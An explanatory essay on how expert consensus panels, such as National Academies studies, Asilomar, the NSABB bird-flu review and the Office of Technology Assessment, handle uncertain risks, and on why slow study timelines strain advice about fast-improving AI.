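# Expert consensus advice on fast-moving AI risks

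## How a consensus study works and why it takes so long

Expert consensus advice is the joint judgement of a group of specialists on a question that decision-makers cannot settle themselves. Governments have sought it on genetic engineering, missile defence, climate change and Covid-19, and they now seek it on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The panels differ in who appoints them, how long they sit and whether their members must agree. But most of them advise on a hazard that experts still dispute, and somebody has to decide what to do about it before the dispute ends.

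The best-known source of such advice in the United States is the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine ("the Academies"), private non-profit bodies that advise the government under a charter President Lincoln signed in 1863. Their main product is the consensus study, a report that an appointed committee agrees on and outside experts review before release. The Academies' *Consensus Studies* defines the purpose of these reports as formal advice on the matters in a "statement of task", the written question that a committee must answer and may not go beyond.

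A consensus study usually takes between six months and two years. Most of its stages are there to prevent a particular way expert advice can go wrong, so getting the advice faster means dropping a safeguard, replacing one or asking a smaller question.

### From the sponsor's question to the released report

The National Academies' *NRC Report Development Procedures*, a set of booklets including one revised in 2005, describes the procedure in detail. Some specifics have changed since, but the outline is still accurate.

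A study starts with a sponsor, usually a federal agency but sometimes Congress or a foundation. Staff and board members of the Academies work out the statement of task, duration and price with the sponsor. The Executive Committee of the Governing Board of the National Research Council, the Academies' operating arm, then approves, changes or rejects the plan. From that point the sponsor has no control over the work. It may suggest committee members but does not choose them, and it cannot propose changes to the report. This guards against a sponsor buying the conclusion it wants, although the sponsor does help write the question. If a committee finds its question badly framed, it must petition the Executive Committee to change it, because a group balanced for one task may be wrong for another. The National Academies' current principles allow changes of scope in response to outside events, but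 only if every sponsor agrees.

The committee has roughly 10 to 20 unpaid members. Staff collect names from many sources, the president of the National Academy of Sciences makes the appointments, and the public can comment on the provisional list. Members disclose their finances, consulting work and public statements in writing, then discuss them in a closed session at the first meeting. Appointments become final only after that discussion. The Academies distinguish between a point of view and a conflict of interest. They expect members to hold opinions and try to balance them, adding people if necessary. A conflict of interest is ordinarily a financial stake that the committee's work could directly affect, and it disqualifies a member unless the Academies judge it unavoidable and disclose it.

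How well this screening works is debatable. In a letter to the Academies, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2021), a watchdog group, objected that the rules ignored any asset worth less than $15,000 and required members to disclose past ties but never excluded anyone for them. It also objected that the public had 20 days to comment on nominees but ordinarily wasn't told about their potential conflicts. POGO's main example was a study of drugs, including cancer drugs, that companies sold in oversized vials, so that patients paid for medicine that went to waste. Two of the 14 committee members had conflicts that the Academies disclosed as unavoidable. By POGO's count, another seven had current or past ties to drug companies that the report didn't mention. A past tie does not prove that a conclusion is slanted, but readers had good reason to want this information, since the committee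 advised Congress against making the companies refund the waste. Conflicts of interest are a bigger problem for studies of AI, because much of the relevant knowledge is held within the companies under study.

The committee then gathers evidence, mostly in public. Under a 1997 law, the public may attend, with few exceptions, any meeting that includes people other than committee members and Academies staff. Outsiders' written submissions go into a file that anyone can inspect. This openness makes private lobbying harder and lets people with relevant knowledge contribute. But POGO had to request the file on the drug study and wait for it, and the Academies did not require the experts who testified to disclose their funding.

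Committees deliberate in closed meetings. For each one, the Academies publish a short notice that lists who attended and which topics came up, but not the substance of the discussion. Members may not brief the sponsor or the press on their likely conclusions. The booklets give two reasons for this. An early briefing can lock a committee into a position that the evidence does not fully support, and it exposes the committee to the charge that the sponsor previewed and approved the conclusions. As a result, a sponsor facing an urgent decision in month ten of a study learns nothing from it, even if the committee reached a firm view in month six.

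When every author is satisfied with the draft, it goes to a second group of experts, whose comments reach the committee anonymously. In their current guidelines, the National Academies ask these reviewers to judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound and whether the draft answers its charge, not whether they agree with it. The committee must consider every comment but need not accept it, and one or two outside arbiters decide whether the revision is good enough. Review protects against groupthink and also catches carelessness. In the older booklets, the Academies call poorly documented conclusions and recommendations the most common fault of drafts. The comments stay confidential permanently, so readers of the final report cannot tell what the reviewers objected to or how hard the committee had to defend a sentence.

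At a 2019 hearing, Peter Blair called outside review essential to the credibility of advice. Blair was an Academies executive who had earlier worked at Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, but he was speaking for himself. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology published the hearing as *Experts Needed* (2020).

Release comes last, and quickly. Sponsors and members of Congress may get a briefing up to 24 hours before the public does.

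### Where the months and the money go

The booklets give six months to two years as the usual duration. The National Academies' *Program Sponsors*, a 2016 web page for clients, gives a range of six to 18 months, with less time for some urgent studies and more for broad ones. Eighteen months is a fair figure for a substantial study. The study Congress ordered on why scientists often fail to reproduce published results took that long, according to Seger (2019) in *National Academies Releases Report on Reproducibility and Replicability in Science*.

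These figures may leave out the time a sponsor spends negotiating the scope and getting a contract through its own offices, because a project in the Academies' flow chart starts only when the funding arrives, after those steps. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large client, an official had to negotiate the work, check whether the price was realistic and evaluate the proposal technically, according to the agency's *National Academies Contract Review Fiscal Year 2008*. Any project above $500,000 also needed its own review panel.

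According to the same document, the Academies planned five committee meetings over a year and a half for a study of the future of biology, at a cost of $410,000. Committee members are busy and unpaid, and finding days when they can all meet probably accounts for a good part of the delay. Schedules also slip. Of the 62 Academies projects that NIH was funding that year, 18 had received extensions, although about a third of the 62 were standing forums and similar bodies with no single report to finish. One panel, on the privacy problems of linking satellite images to survey data, ran for four years.

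Costs vary too much for an average to be very informative. NIH had spent about $31.5 million on those 62 projects by the end of that fiscal year, or roughly half a million dollars each, but that average includes forums as well as studies and leaves out what other sponsors paid. The drug-vial study cost $1.2 million.

The Academies have been trying to get quicker. Blair told the House committee in 2019 that the Academies were considering shorter reports and ways to give Congress information while a study was still under way. In June 2025 the National Academies (2025) announced that they would fold most of the work of five divisions into two centres to be more "nimble" and timely, though money was plainly a motive too. They describe one of their faster products, the rapid expert consultation, as a timely answer from specialists to an urgent, narrow question. They state that it carries no consensus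 findings, conclusions or recommendations, so a client who wants the full authority of a committee still has to wait for one.

### What the committee agrees to

Consensus here means that every member signs off on the text. It isn't reached by majority vote or by averaging opinions. Most committees end with a unanimous report, but in their booklets the National Academies warn members not to give up too much for unanimity. They say an explanation of why members disagree may be more valuable than unanimous conclusions too limited to help anyone.

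A member who cannot accept the majority's view may write a dissent. Under the older rules, a dissent could run to 5,000 words and appeared as an appendix, noted in the introduction and table of contents. It had to stay within the statement of task and could not misrepresent the majority. The Academies described it as a last resort for rare occasions. Their current review guidelines contain no passage on dissent, so these details may reflect only the practice of the 2000s.

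Dissent on these terms suits a member who rejects a main conclusion, but it does little for one who thinks a risk is twice as likely as a colleague does. That member is unlikely to write an appendix about the difference, and it is easier to soften the report's wording until both can sign. Readers then can't tell whether the wording is cautious because the evidence was weak or because the committee was split.

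The committee signs several kinds of statement. In ordinary usage, a finding describes the evidence, a conclusion is what the committee infers from it, and a recommendation is a request for somebody to act. To take an invented example, "In two trials, novices with an AI model did no better at a laboratory task than novices without one" would be a finding. "Present models add little to what a novice can do in a laboratory" would be a conclusion. It goes further than the trials, since other novices, tasks or models might give another result. "The Department of Health should repeat these trials every six months" would be a recommendation. Reviewers look for evidence and argument behind both conclusions and recommendations. They also check that each recommendation addresses a specific actor with the power to carry it out, and that the committee says when a conclusion or recommendation rests mainly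 on value judgements or its own collective opinion. The distinction matters for a fast-moving subject because the conclusion about "present models" can become false within months, although the finding about the trials stays true. The recommendation may still be sound then, and the case for it may even be stronger.

### Two rules that matter for AI

In their current principles, the National Academies promise never to revise a past report that has passed review, "even if the context or the science has evolved". The only exception is a minor correction of fact soon after publication. They also will not remove the report from their website. This policy is sensible because it preserves an honest record of what experts believed at a given date and prevents later governments from having unwelcome reports rewritten. Revisiting a topic requires a new study. The Academies may update a draft while the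 committee is still at work, and they name rapidly evolving technologies as a reason to do so. After review, they can make only minor editorial corrections. A report's account of what AI systems can do is therefore fixed at sign-off, even though those systems keep changing.

The same principles rule out work "for which an evidence base is insufficient", along with projects that would require the Academies to make value judgements. This protects their credibility, since a committee without evidence can offer only the opinions of eminent people. But the Academies accept in their older booklets that agencies often have to decide about risks without conclusive evidence, and that the reasoned judgement of committee members is then crucial. They ask only that the committee clearly separate such judgement from conclusions based on evidence. So incomplete evidence does not automatically bar a study,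 and much depends on how strictly the Executive Committee reads the rule. A strict reading would keep the Academies silent on the newest hazards, for which governments have the least help from elsewhere.

### The evidence dilemma and the arithmetic of delay

This difficulty is known in AI policy as the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on AI risks before the evidence is clear and waiting until it may be too late. A government that acts early may burden a useful technology to prevent a danger that never appears, or may require safeguards that turn out not to work. A government that waits may not get proof until the harm has happened. According to *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Express Tribune, the UN's scientific panel on AI said in July 2026 that policymakers need robust evidence to regulate well, but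 that the evidence is struggling to keep pace. Waiting does not reliably solve this problem, because if systems change faster than researchers can study them, new evidence will describe systems that are already out of date.

The panel also reported that the "task complexity" AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. A common measure of this is the time a skilled person would need for the tasks that a system can complete. If that time doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over a study of *t* months. Over an 18-month study, the factor is 2^(18/7), or about 6, if doubling takes seven months, and 2^(18/4), or about 23, if it takes four. The table compares this growth with growth over other periods, including the 41 days of the fast-track climate review. *National Academies launches ‘fast-track’ climate review ahead of EPA rulemaking* (Guillén, 2025) reported the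 launch of that review.

| Time from start to release | Growth if the length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 41 days | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 18 months | 6-fold | 23-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold |

Suppose the best AI systems can do one day of a programmer's work when the sponsor signs the contract. Eighteen months later, they can do between six and 23 working days of it. If the study takes only 41 days, as the 41-day study did, they can do a day and an hour or two of it when the study ends.

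This overstates how out of date the report will be, because a committee keeps reading while it writes. The full factor applies to what the Academies fixed at the outset, which is the question and, for the most part, the committee's membership. The evidence dates from the last draft. If review and editing took four months, the systems would have advanced by a factor of 1.5 to 2 by release, which a careful reader can allow for. Under the no-revision rule, the report then stays fixed, and the first year after publication adds another factor of 3 to 8.

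Task length is also only a rough stand-in for risk. It measures what a system can do, but harm also depends on who has access to the system, what safeguards surround it, what its users want and how well everyone else can defend themselves. Some of these can improve while capability grows. Danger also doesn't have to rise in step with task length. Ten doublings might change nothing about a given threat and the eleventh might remove the last obstacle to it, in which case a growth factor is little help in deciding when to worry. The growth rate may not last either, since the UN panel expected that shortages of energy and good data could slow progress. Plenty of useful advice also hardly depends on the rate. A recommendation that companies report serious accidents, for example, would still be useful after task length had grown 23-fold in 18 months. The growth figures do support a narrower claim,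 that any statement that "current systems cannot do this" needs a date and will probably need checking before a slow study is published.

### How to judge the advice

A panel can be fast and still give worthless advice. The standard test comes from David Cash and colleagues, who studied in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) why some scientific advice on the environment influences decisions and some does not. They argued that advice is likely to work when the people concerned see it as credible, relevant to the decision ("salient" was their word) and legitimate. Credible advice has sound evidence and argument behind it. Relevant advice answers the question the decision-maker faces, in time to be useful. Legitimate advice comes from a process that treated people with different values and interests fairly. Cash and colleagues also warned that strengthening one of these usually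 weakens the others, and the Academies' procedure shows this. Outside review makes advice more credible but adds months, which makes it less relevant. Strict conflict-of-interest rules help legitimacy but can keep out the people who know the technology best.

All three depend partly on perception, so they are hard to check after the fact. Answering four simpler questions about a particular case gives most of the same information.

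Checking whether the advice arrived before the decision that prompted it requires the dates of both. Sometimes there is no decision date, because nobody had a decision to make.

A panel might show disagreement by printing a dissent, giving a range or publishing each member's probability, or it might hide the disagreement with vague wording.

Scoring a report on whether its claims held up gives timid panels an unfair advantage, because a panel that asserts very little will seldom be wrong. So the score has to account for how much the panel was willing to say.

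The hardest question to answer is who acted on the advice. Officials often cite experts to support decisions they have already made, so a law that matches a report is weak evidence that the report caused it. Better evidence is a decision-maker who changed plans after reading the advice, or a rule that copies a provision nobody had proposed before the panel did.

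## Two decisions on risky biology: gene splicing in 1974–76 and the bird-flu papers of 2011–12

In 1974 and again in 2011, biologists had to give advice about a danger nobody had yet observed. In 1974 they worried that gene splicing, the joining of DNA from different organisms, might produce a harmful microbe by accident. In 2011 they worried that someone might use two unpublished papers on bird flu to make one deliberately. Both groups began with caution and later relaxed it, but one told the public much more about its disagreements than the other did.

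### A pause before the evidence

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a younger microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and then postponed that part of the work. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson directed NIH from 1975 to 1981 and was responsible for its rules on gene splicing, so he had a stake in how people remembered them, but he worked from archives, tape recordings and interviews with participants.

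By June 1973 other researchers had made splicing much easier, and scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy asked Berg to take charge. He picked six colleagues, and the seven met for one day, on 17 April 1974. Berg later recalled one of them, Norton Zinder, saying that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

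In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter released by the National Academy of Sciences in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to hold off voluntarily on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself and might spread. They asked colleagues to think carefully before splicing other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to stop. They also asked NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the pause would delay or even prevent some worthwhile research.

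The request had no legal force. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The 11 signatures made the group look more united than it had been. Stanley Cohen, a Stanford colleague of Berg's, worked on plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. He had asked to join the committee, but Berg turned him down. When Cohen learned that no plasmid expert had attended the April meeting, he threatened to publish his own letter, and Berg invited him to sign the committee's. The group became a formal Academy committee only in late May, after reaching its conclusions, because the Academy's president did not want the letter to look like private correspondence. The letter therefore had the Academy's endorsement, but nobody had balanced the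 group's membership the way the Academies now try to for a consensus study.

### Asilomar, February 1975

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants in their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 came from abroad and 21 were journalists. They had invited people who were doing recombinant DNA research or considering it, people chosen by the session chairs, and experts on the hazards. Many of those judging the risk therefore wanted to get back to the experiments.

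Some participants thought the proposed precautions were too strict. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now called for an end to the pause without the restrictions that one working group had drafted. Joshua Lederberg, a prominent geneticist, feared that the group's recommendations would become law. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked which of its members had experience handling germs that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. He later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad".

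Others thought the precautions were too weak. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, was the only member of the animal-virus group who refused to sign its report. The majority believed most of the work could go ahead under existing guidelines for cancer viruses. Lewis argued in a one-page minority report that scientists should wait for carriers (the DNA that takes a new gene into a cell) that were safe at least in theory. A day later the group unanimously signed an amended version that endorsed crippled organisms as well as secure laboratories. Lewis may have persuaded them, but the idea was already gaining support. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, had led a session that afternoon on designing organisms that could not survive if they escaped.

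In an open letter, Science for the People, an activist group of scientists, argued that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

The participants were under pressure to agree. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, had told them at the start that if they could not reach consensus, there was nobody else to turn to. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits and government regulation that might follow. Fredrickson thought this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers stayed up that night writing a provisional statement and had until noon the next day to get it accepted.

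Berg hoped to avoid formal votes but held several by show of hands. Before the last vote, Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. Four or five people voted against, and Fredrickson names five: Cohen, Watson, Lederberg, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky. Not every vote in favour meant agreement. Anderson voted yes, and explained 15 years later that he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative.

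### Matching precautions to a guess

The participants could not measure the risk, because the most informative experiments were the ones they thought might be dangerous. They agreed that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out this recommendation in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* and described four levels of containment, from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed facilities with airlocks and showers.

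They assigned experiments to levels based on what biologists already knew. If two kinds of bacteria swapped genes in nature, combining their genes in a lab probably created nothing new, so the lowest level was usually enough. Combining genes from species that did not normally exchange them required at least the second level. Experiments with DNA from mammals and birds belonged at the third, because that DNA was more likely than DNA from simpler animals to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. A few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous germs, were too risky to do with the facilities of the time.

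These were educated guesses. Mammalian DNA ranked high because nobody could rule out a hidden virus, although nobody had found one escaping from a splicing experiment. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that the estimates were "difficult and intuitive at first" and called the risk levels interim, to be raised or lowered with experience. They wanted the strictest standards at the beginning and yearly meetings to reassess them.

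They also specified some changes to the rules in advance. Researchers could do certain experiments at a lower level of physical containment once they had bred safer host organisms or fully characterised a piece of DNA. This conditional advice gave scientists a reason to make the work safer. But Berg and colleagues asked only for research on the biggest unknown, whether the usual laboratory bacteria could survive and do harm outside the laboratory. They did not specify what result would be good enough to relax the rules.

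### One day to adopt, nearly four years to loosen

NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time on 28 February 1975, the day after the conference closed, and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The Academy's review of the final text lasted until 20 May, and *Science* published it on 6 June. The government was therefore using the advice 14 weeks before most scientists could read the reviewed version. Acting this early was much less reckless with temporary precautions than it would be with a firm claim about how dangerous something is, because the government could correct a mistake later and the harm in the meantime was mostly delayed research.

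Fredrickson at NIH was responsible for turning the Asilomar principles into technical guidelines, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The agency invited public comment on a draft and published the guidelines in July 1976, over a year after the conference.

Some of the evidence for loosening the rules was available from the start. At Asilomar, Anderson and a British colleague, William Smith, presented experiments suggesting that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. One working group had made similar calculations, but according to Fredrickson the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. In 1977 experts at a conference in Falmouth concluded that the strain had no serious chance of being turned into a dangerous germ by accident. NIH still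 did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978.

The science can't explain all of this delay. By then gene splicing had become a public controversy, with bills in Congress and disputes in towns such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, over whether to allow the work at all. An agency that relaxes a safety rule during such a fight needs both good data and a public that believes it isn't just giving scientists what they want. In 1979 NIH broadened its advisory committee to include a wider range of views. Berg himself became unsure whether speaking out had been worth the trouble. Distillations magazine quotes him as telling a television interviewer in March 1977 that it had been right "in that time and place" but that he didn't know what he would answer if he had to do it over again.

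None of the feared hazards had appeared by 1991, when Fredrickson was writing. He argued that this should not count in judging Asilomar, since nobody could have known it in 1975. That is fair to the people involved, but the record is still evidence about their estimates. The strict rules might explain the absence of accidents while they applied, but they are a less likely explanation after 1978, when scientists were doing far more of this work under looser rules. The early estimates of risk were probably too high. However, Berg and colleagues had warned in 1975 that many of the hazards might turn out to be less serious or less likely than they then suspected, so they had not claimed much that later evidence could refute.

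### What Asilomar left out

Fredrickson summarises the criticisms of Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy. Krimsky objected to how the organisers chose participants and controlled dissent, the unclear decision-making, the narrow limits they set on discussion and the public's small role. He thought they could have asked for nominations from specialists in infectious disease and included environmental and workers' health groups. He admitted that they might then have lost control of the issues.

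Critics also say the organisers left deliberate misuse and ethics off the agenda. They are right about misuse. In the 1974 letter and the Asilomar statement, Berg and his colleagues wrote about accidents and about organisms spreading unnoticed, but never about somebody building a dangerous one on purpose. The criticism about ethics is only partly right. The organisers listed "ethical and legal concerns" among the programme's five subjects, but by Fredrickson's account the lawyers who covered it talked mostly about regulation and liability. The most direct challenge to scientists deciding this alone came in the open letter, and nobody took it up in the formal sessions.

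Narrowing the question probably made it possible to finish in four days. It also left biologists with no agreed way to handle misuse when that became the central issue with the bird-flu papers, as it is now with AI-designed viruses.

### The bird-flu papers: unanimous, then split

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on "dual-use" research, which people could use for good or harm. In the autumn of 2011 the government asked the board about two papers awaiting publication. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands led one study, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the other. Both teams had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but about 60% of those known to have caught it have died.

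*Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013) reprints the official statements on the case. On 20 December 2011, NIH announced that the board had advised the authors and journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. The advice was not binding, but the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, agreed with it and passed it on, and the journals held the papers back. On 20 January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in some of their experiments.

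At the end of January, the members wrote in *Science* that they had been unanimous, and that the potential harm was unusually large and exceeded the benefits of full publication. They compared the situation to Asilomar.

Their advice depended on a way to send the missing details privately to the scientists and health officials who needed them. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people, some of them directly involved in the research. The group concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, and thought that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing details themselves. It preferred full publication, but only after a review of laboratory safety and an effort to explain the research to the public.

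The government then reconvened the NSABB in a closed session on 29 and 30 March. The NSABB (2012) reported in its *Findings and Recommendations* that both authors had since revised their papers, adding data and clarifying their results. The board also saw new, unpublished information about how the virus was spreading and evolving in nature, received a classified security briefing, and questioned the authors and other experts. The members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

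Both sides had read Fouchier's revised paper but disagreed about what it showed. The majority did not think the viruses in it were both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so they saw no near-term danger from publishing. The minority thought the viruses did appear to be both, and that the paper would directly help someone misuse the research. They were less worried about Kawaoka's work because his team had used milder strains.

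They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the findings to help officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses and choose vaccines. Its members also worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States appeared to hide useful health information. The minority replied that viruses in nature might evolve differently from those in the laboratory, and that existing monitoring was too weak to catch a fast-spreading virus in time anyway.

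New evidence may not fully explain the reversal. In January the members had weighed harm against benefit. In March the board made restriction harder to justify by presuming in favour of publishing unless there was a significant near-term risk of direct misuse, or a danger so great that no benefit could justify it. The choice had also changed, because in December the members could hope that health officials would still get the details, but by March that looked unlikely. The board did not say how many votes each of these factors had changed.

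On 20 April, three weeks after the vote, NIH's director, Francis Collins, announced that he and the health secretary accepted the advice on both papers. The advice came in time for the decision about publishing but far too late for the decision about whether to do the experiments. The board recognised this when it urged the government to deal with such problems early in a project rather than when a paper is ready to print.

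It is still hard to tell whether the majority judged the danger correctly. Nobody is publicly known to have misused the papers, but the minority feared a rare event, so years without one are only weak evidence that they were wrong.

### The complaint about the March meeting

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six. In a letter to NIH, he attacked the agenda and the choice of speakers. *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (660 CityNews, 2012) dates the letter to 12 April. It leaked almost at once. The fullest account is *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (CIDRAP News, 2012). Osterholm's research centre publishes CIDRAP News.

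Osterholm wrote that officials had "designed" the meeting "to produce the outcome that occurred", although he did not accuse them of a sinister motive. His most serious point was that the technical experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the experiments did the same kind of research themselves, and the board's decision would affect their own work. He also complained that the board had heard from nobody doing front-line monitoring of the virus, and he called the security briefing one of the most useless he had ever heard. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in full, said he had raised valid points.

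Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy, answered point by point in a letter that CIDRAP News reported in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She denied that officials had planned for any particular result. She wrote that NIH had sent members the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and could find no comment on it from Osterholm. She also said that officials from the WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had represented the people who monitor and control the virus, and that many members had told her the security briefing was thorough and helpful. The board, she wrote, had been asked to judge the revised papers, not to reconsider its advice on the originals.

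Outsiders can't settle most of this because the meeting was closed and the briefing secret. Osterholm said he had tried to get other senior flu experts invited, while Patterson wrote that NIH had received no suggestions from him. Patterson did not really answer the point about the experts' interests. She replied that the board's own members were specialists chosen for their impartiality, but impartial members can still reach a slanted conclusion if everyone who briefs them has the same stake in the answer. The Academies' rules on conflicts of interest, which apply to committee members, would not prevent this either.

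### What readers could learn about the disagreement

In the Asilomar statement of June 1975, Berg and colleagues acknowledged that participants' assessments of the risks "may differ", then gave a single set of recommendations. They did not report a vote count, explain the opponents' reasons or mention Lewis's minority report. In their separate report to the Academy, the organisers mentioned contrary views but called the acceptance of the recommendations "nearly unanimous". They also proposed that the Academy keep the tapes of the discussion and forbid anyone to copy or distribute them. The public learned about the arguments anyway, because journalists had attended and were free to write once the conference ended.

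The NSABB let no reporters in, but its March findings are much more informative about the split. The board reported a separate result for each paper and gave both sides' reasons. A health official could see that a third of the voters objected to one paper and none to the other, and that much of the dispute was over a factual question about the viruses, which further evidence might settle. The board did not name the six objectors, and Osterholm's and Ehrlich's votes became public only through the leaked letter and the reporting on it.

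This mattered more for the bird-flu papers than it would have for Asilomar, because NIH could tighten or loosen a laboratory rule when new evidence came in, but nobody can withdraw a method once a journal has printed it. Under the December advice, the authors could still publish the details later. Following the March advice would be irreversible, so the officials who had to accept or reject it had good reason to want to see the minority's argument.

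Neither group published its members' estimates of how likely an accident or an attack was. The 12 and the 6 might have had quite similar estimates but disagreed about how much risk to accept, or their estimates might have differed by a factor of a hundred.

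## The US Office of Technology Assessment: advice without forced agreement

The bird-flu board could report a 12 to 6 split because its members had voted. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), Congress's own technical advisory agency, instead consulted outside experts without asking them to agree with each other or with the resulting report. OTA's staff wrote the reports and took responsibility for them, whereas every member of an Academies committee has to accept the text.

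Congress created OTA in 1972 because members were tired of relying on the executive branch for technical advice about the executive branch's own projects. Representative Chuck Mosher complained that they were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". The office's job was technology assessment, the study of what a technology can do, what it may cause and what policy choices it opens. The Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, covers its rules, budget and critics in detail.

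### How the office worked

OTA could start an assessment only at the request of a committee chair, its governing board, or its director after consulting the board. A chair could also forward a request from the committee's senior minority member. The board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, plus the director, who had no vote. The even split kept the majority party from running the office alone, although Democrats controlled the House until OTA's final year and so held the committee chairs there.

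From fiscal year 1985, Congress capped the permanent staff at 143, and OTA hired contractors for much of the specialist work. Advisory panels criticised the drafts, but the staff decided what to change. Because the staff controlled the conclusions, OTA could use people with a financial or professional stake in the answer.

OTA also gave Congress a set of options rather than recommending a policy. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that members of Congress often want experts to explain the pros and cons of each choice, not tell them what to do, so that they can make up their own minds. That suits a legislature, whose members disagree about goals as well as facts. But it also means advisers don't have to say which option they think is best, even when that would be their most useful advice.

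OTA's directors sometimes disagreed with Congress about whom the office served. According to *Office of Technology Assessment*, an encyclopedia entry, OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, drew up the office's own list of priority subjects because he wanted it to be more than an adjunct of the congressional committees. He had a point, because an office meant to give early warning has to study subjects no committee is asking about yet, though it also needs committees that will defend its budget.

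### Could anyone trust the software?

OTA's most contested work was on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", the missile-defence programme that President Reagan proposed in March 1983. In a 1984 background paper for OTA, the physicist Ashton Carter judged a near-perfect defence too remote a prospect to guide policy. OTA's 1985 report covered the policy questions but could evaluate little of the engineering, because the programme was new and had no specific design. Congress then passed a law requiring a third study, on whether the system was feasible, whether it could survive an attack on itself, and whether its software requirements could be met.

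The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) had an 18-member advisory panel that included executives from defence contractors, scientists from the weapons laboratories and academic computer scientists. One member became chief scientist of the Pentagon's SDI office before the report came out. OTA printed every member's name with a note that taking part "does not imply endorsement of the report".

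The SDI office planned to build the defence in three phases. The first would use space-based rockets to hit Soviet missiles as they rose, and ground-based rockets to hit surviving warheads before they re-entered the atmosphere. OTA thought this phase might be deployable between 1995 and 2000 on very optimistic assumptions. It might then stop anywhere from a few to "a modest fraction" of the attacking warheads. Soviet anti-satellite weapons would be a serious threat to it. The SDI office had not seriously studied what would happen if both countries put similar defences in space.

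Even this limited defence relied heavily on computers. In one of OTA's examples, 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets, with one warhead aimed at each of 500 targets and three at each of the other 500. The defenders have 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If they pick warheads at random, each warhead has an even chance of getting through. About 250 of the lightly attacked targets survive (500 × 1/2) and about 62 of the others (500 × 1/8), or 312 in all. If they protect the lightly attacked targets first, all 500 of those survive, and the remaining 500 interceptors can save another 166. That more than doubles the survivors, but only if the computers can work out where each warhead is heading, tell warheads from decoys and assign the interceptors while the attack is under way.

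OTA doubted that anyone could be confident of such software. Other large systems, such as the long-distance telephone network, had become dependable only after years of use, during which engineers found and fixed faults. A missile defence would probably be used in war only once. OTA therefore saw "a significant probability" that the system would "suffer a catastrophic failure" in its first war, which it defined as losing at least 90% of its performance. It also thought the system might fail the more realistic peacetime tests, and did not expect better programming methods to change this much in the foreseeable future.

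The SDI office disagreed, and OTA printed the office's reply in the same finding. Officials said the software problems were manageable, that adequate testing would be possible, and that the military had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Aegis ship-defence system without testing either completely. OTA answered that Aegis and the other available precedents differed significantly from a full missile defence. A member of Congress could follow this dispute without reading a technical appendix. OTA did not report how many of the 18 panel members shared its judgement, so their views are much harder to determine.

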